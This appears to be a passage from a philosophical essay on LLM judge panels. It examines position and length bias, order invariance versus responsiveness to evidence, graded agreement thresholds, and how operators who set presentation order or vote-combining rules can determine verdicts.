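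The enlarged procedure arguably makes a judgment rather than only hiding its members' instability, because the panel is now the whole procedure and the separate votes are steps within it. A careful teacher may likewise read two essays in both orders before deciding, and we don't say that the teacher has no view just because the first impressions conflict. Polling both orders can also remove a constant position bias and reveal a preference that either order alone would have obscured.

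The other answer is that the procedure only hides the instability. The teacher notices that the two impressions conflict and thinks again, whereas the operator's rule just counts the verdicts. If the rule records a tie, the result looks the same whether the judge saw no difference between the answers or picked the first one both times. To avoid losing this information, *BayesJudge* estimates each judge's position bias and reports a probability for X, for Y and for a tie instead of a single label.

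A sceptic might add that any procedure is invariant if it polls every presentation. Suppose an operator writes X or Y at random beside each of the four presentations and reports the more common letter, or a tie. The result doesn't depend on which presentation the operator starts with, even though nobody has compared the answers.

As the sceptic says, invariance of this kind is no evidence of judgment, but the enlarged procedure may still judge. A better test is whether its result holds under presentations the poll left out. Suppose the operator adds a third wording in both orders, for 18 more votes. X would lose its lead on the split pair if it received only seven of them, but would still win the steady pair by 32 to 22 if it received none.

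### Stable for the wrong reason

A panel that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first, because order doesn't affect length. Real judges also lean toward longer answers. In the study of summaries, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, and about 57% once the researchers limited the summaries' length.

A panel that gives the same answer to everything is even more stable across framings. If a safety panel calls every record "unsafe", its verdict doesn't depend on how the policy is worded or on what the AI agent did.

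A panel therefore also has to respond to evidence. Let $V(f, e)$ be its verdict under presentation $f$ when the candidates and other relevant evidence are $e$. Invariance compares verdicts across presentations, while responsiveness compares them across changes in the evidence:

$$V(f,e) \neq V(f,e')$$

Here $e'$ is a change in the evidence that reverses which answer is better. For the steady pair, an operator could insert a serious factual error into X without changing its length. If X still received seven to nine votes, its earlier wins would be poor evidence that the panel had judged its quality. The operator could also pad Y with repetition, which should not gain it votes. A panel that responds only to length would fail both tests, though it might still count as judging which answer is longer.

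A judge could be stable on every pair and still be inconsistent across pairs, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The summary study looked for such circles in sets of three summaries where the judge had picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these sets contained one, although in some conditions fewer than a fifth of all sets qualified for the check. This suggests that the preferences that survive a change of order usually form a ranking. That ranking may not be based on quality, because a ranking by length would contain no circles either.

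### All or nothing?

The steady pair meets the strict invariance condition, which allows no exceptions, and the split pair does not. But under this condition, if X received 8, 8, 8 and 4 votes across four presentations of another pair, the panel would have no judgment about that pair, even though only one presentation went against X.

The strict version also becomes harder to meet as an operator tests more presentations, but whether a panel has a judgment should not depend on how many are tested. Suppose each presentation has a 2% chance of producing an odd verdict, independently of the others. The panel would pass a test of four presentations 92% of the time ($0.98^4$), but a test of 100 only 13% of the time ($0.98^{100}$).

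A graded version avoids this by measuring the share of presentations that produce the same verdict. This share is 50% for the split pair, 75% for the pair with one odd result and 100% for the steady pair. More testing makes the estimate more precise without making the condition harder to meet. But someone still has to decide how much agreement is enough, and Pettit's account of robustness doesn't set that threshold either.

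We could avoid a threshold by treating "the panel judges X better" as true to a degree, as some logicians treat vague sentences. But their usual rule for "and", which makes a combined sentence as true as its least true part, gives a strange result for the split pair. "The panel judges X better" and "the panel judges Y better" would each be true to degree 0.5, and so would the claim that the panel judges X better and judges Y better, although no presentation produced that result. On the supervaluationist reading, this claim is false.

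It makes more sense to treat the degree of agreement across framings as a measure of how firmly a panel holds a view, and to let the threshold depend on the use. An operator sorting thousands of answers might accept 75% agreement. An operator reporting a single verdict that matters to somebody has good reason to require more and to publish the vote counts.

### Who decided?

On the split pair, as in the opening example, whoever sets the order determines which answer wins. No single member has as much influence, because X wins by 7 to 2 or 6 to 3 when it comes first, and one changed vote would not reverse either result. An operator who knows this and puts X first has in effect made the decision, so it would be misleading to say that the panel chose X. This is a mild form of the rigging that Pettit describes. If a coin toss sets the order, the winner is a matter of chance. On the steady pair,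 neither the operator nor a coin toss can determine the winner this way.

Cariani and colleagues point out that if a group's procedure gives different results under different framings, the group must choose a framing before it votes. If the framings differ only in the order of two answers, the members would have nothing to debate, because nobody can argue on the merits that one answer should come first.

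Polling both orders takes this power away from whoever sets the order, but gives some of it to whoever chooses how to combine the votes. An operator who wants X to win the split pair can pool the votes, and one who wants to avoid naming a winner can require every presentation to agree. The operator should therefore fix both the combining rule and the set of presentations before seeing the votes. The choice of rule doesn't affect the steady pair, which X wins either way.
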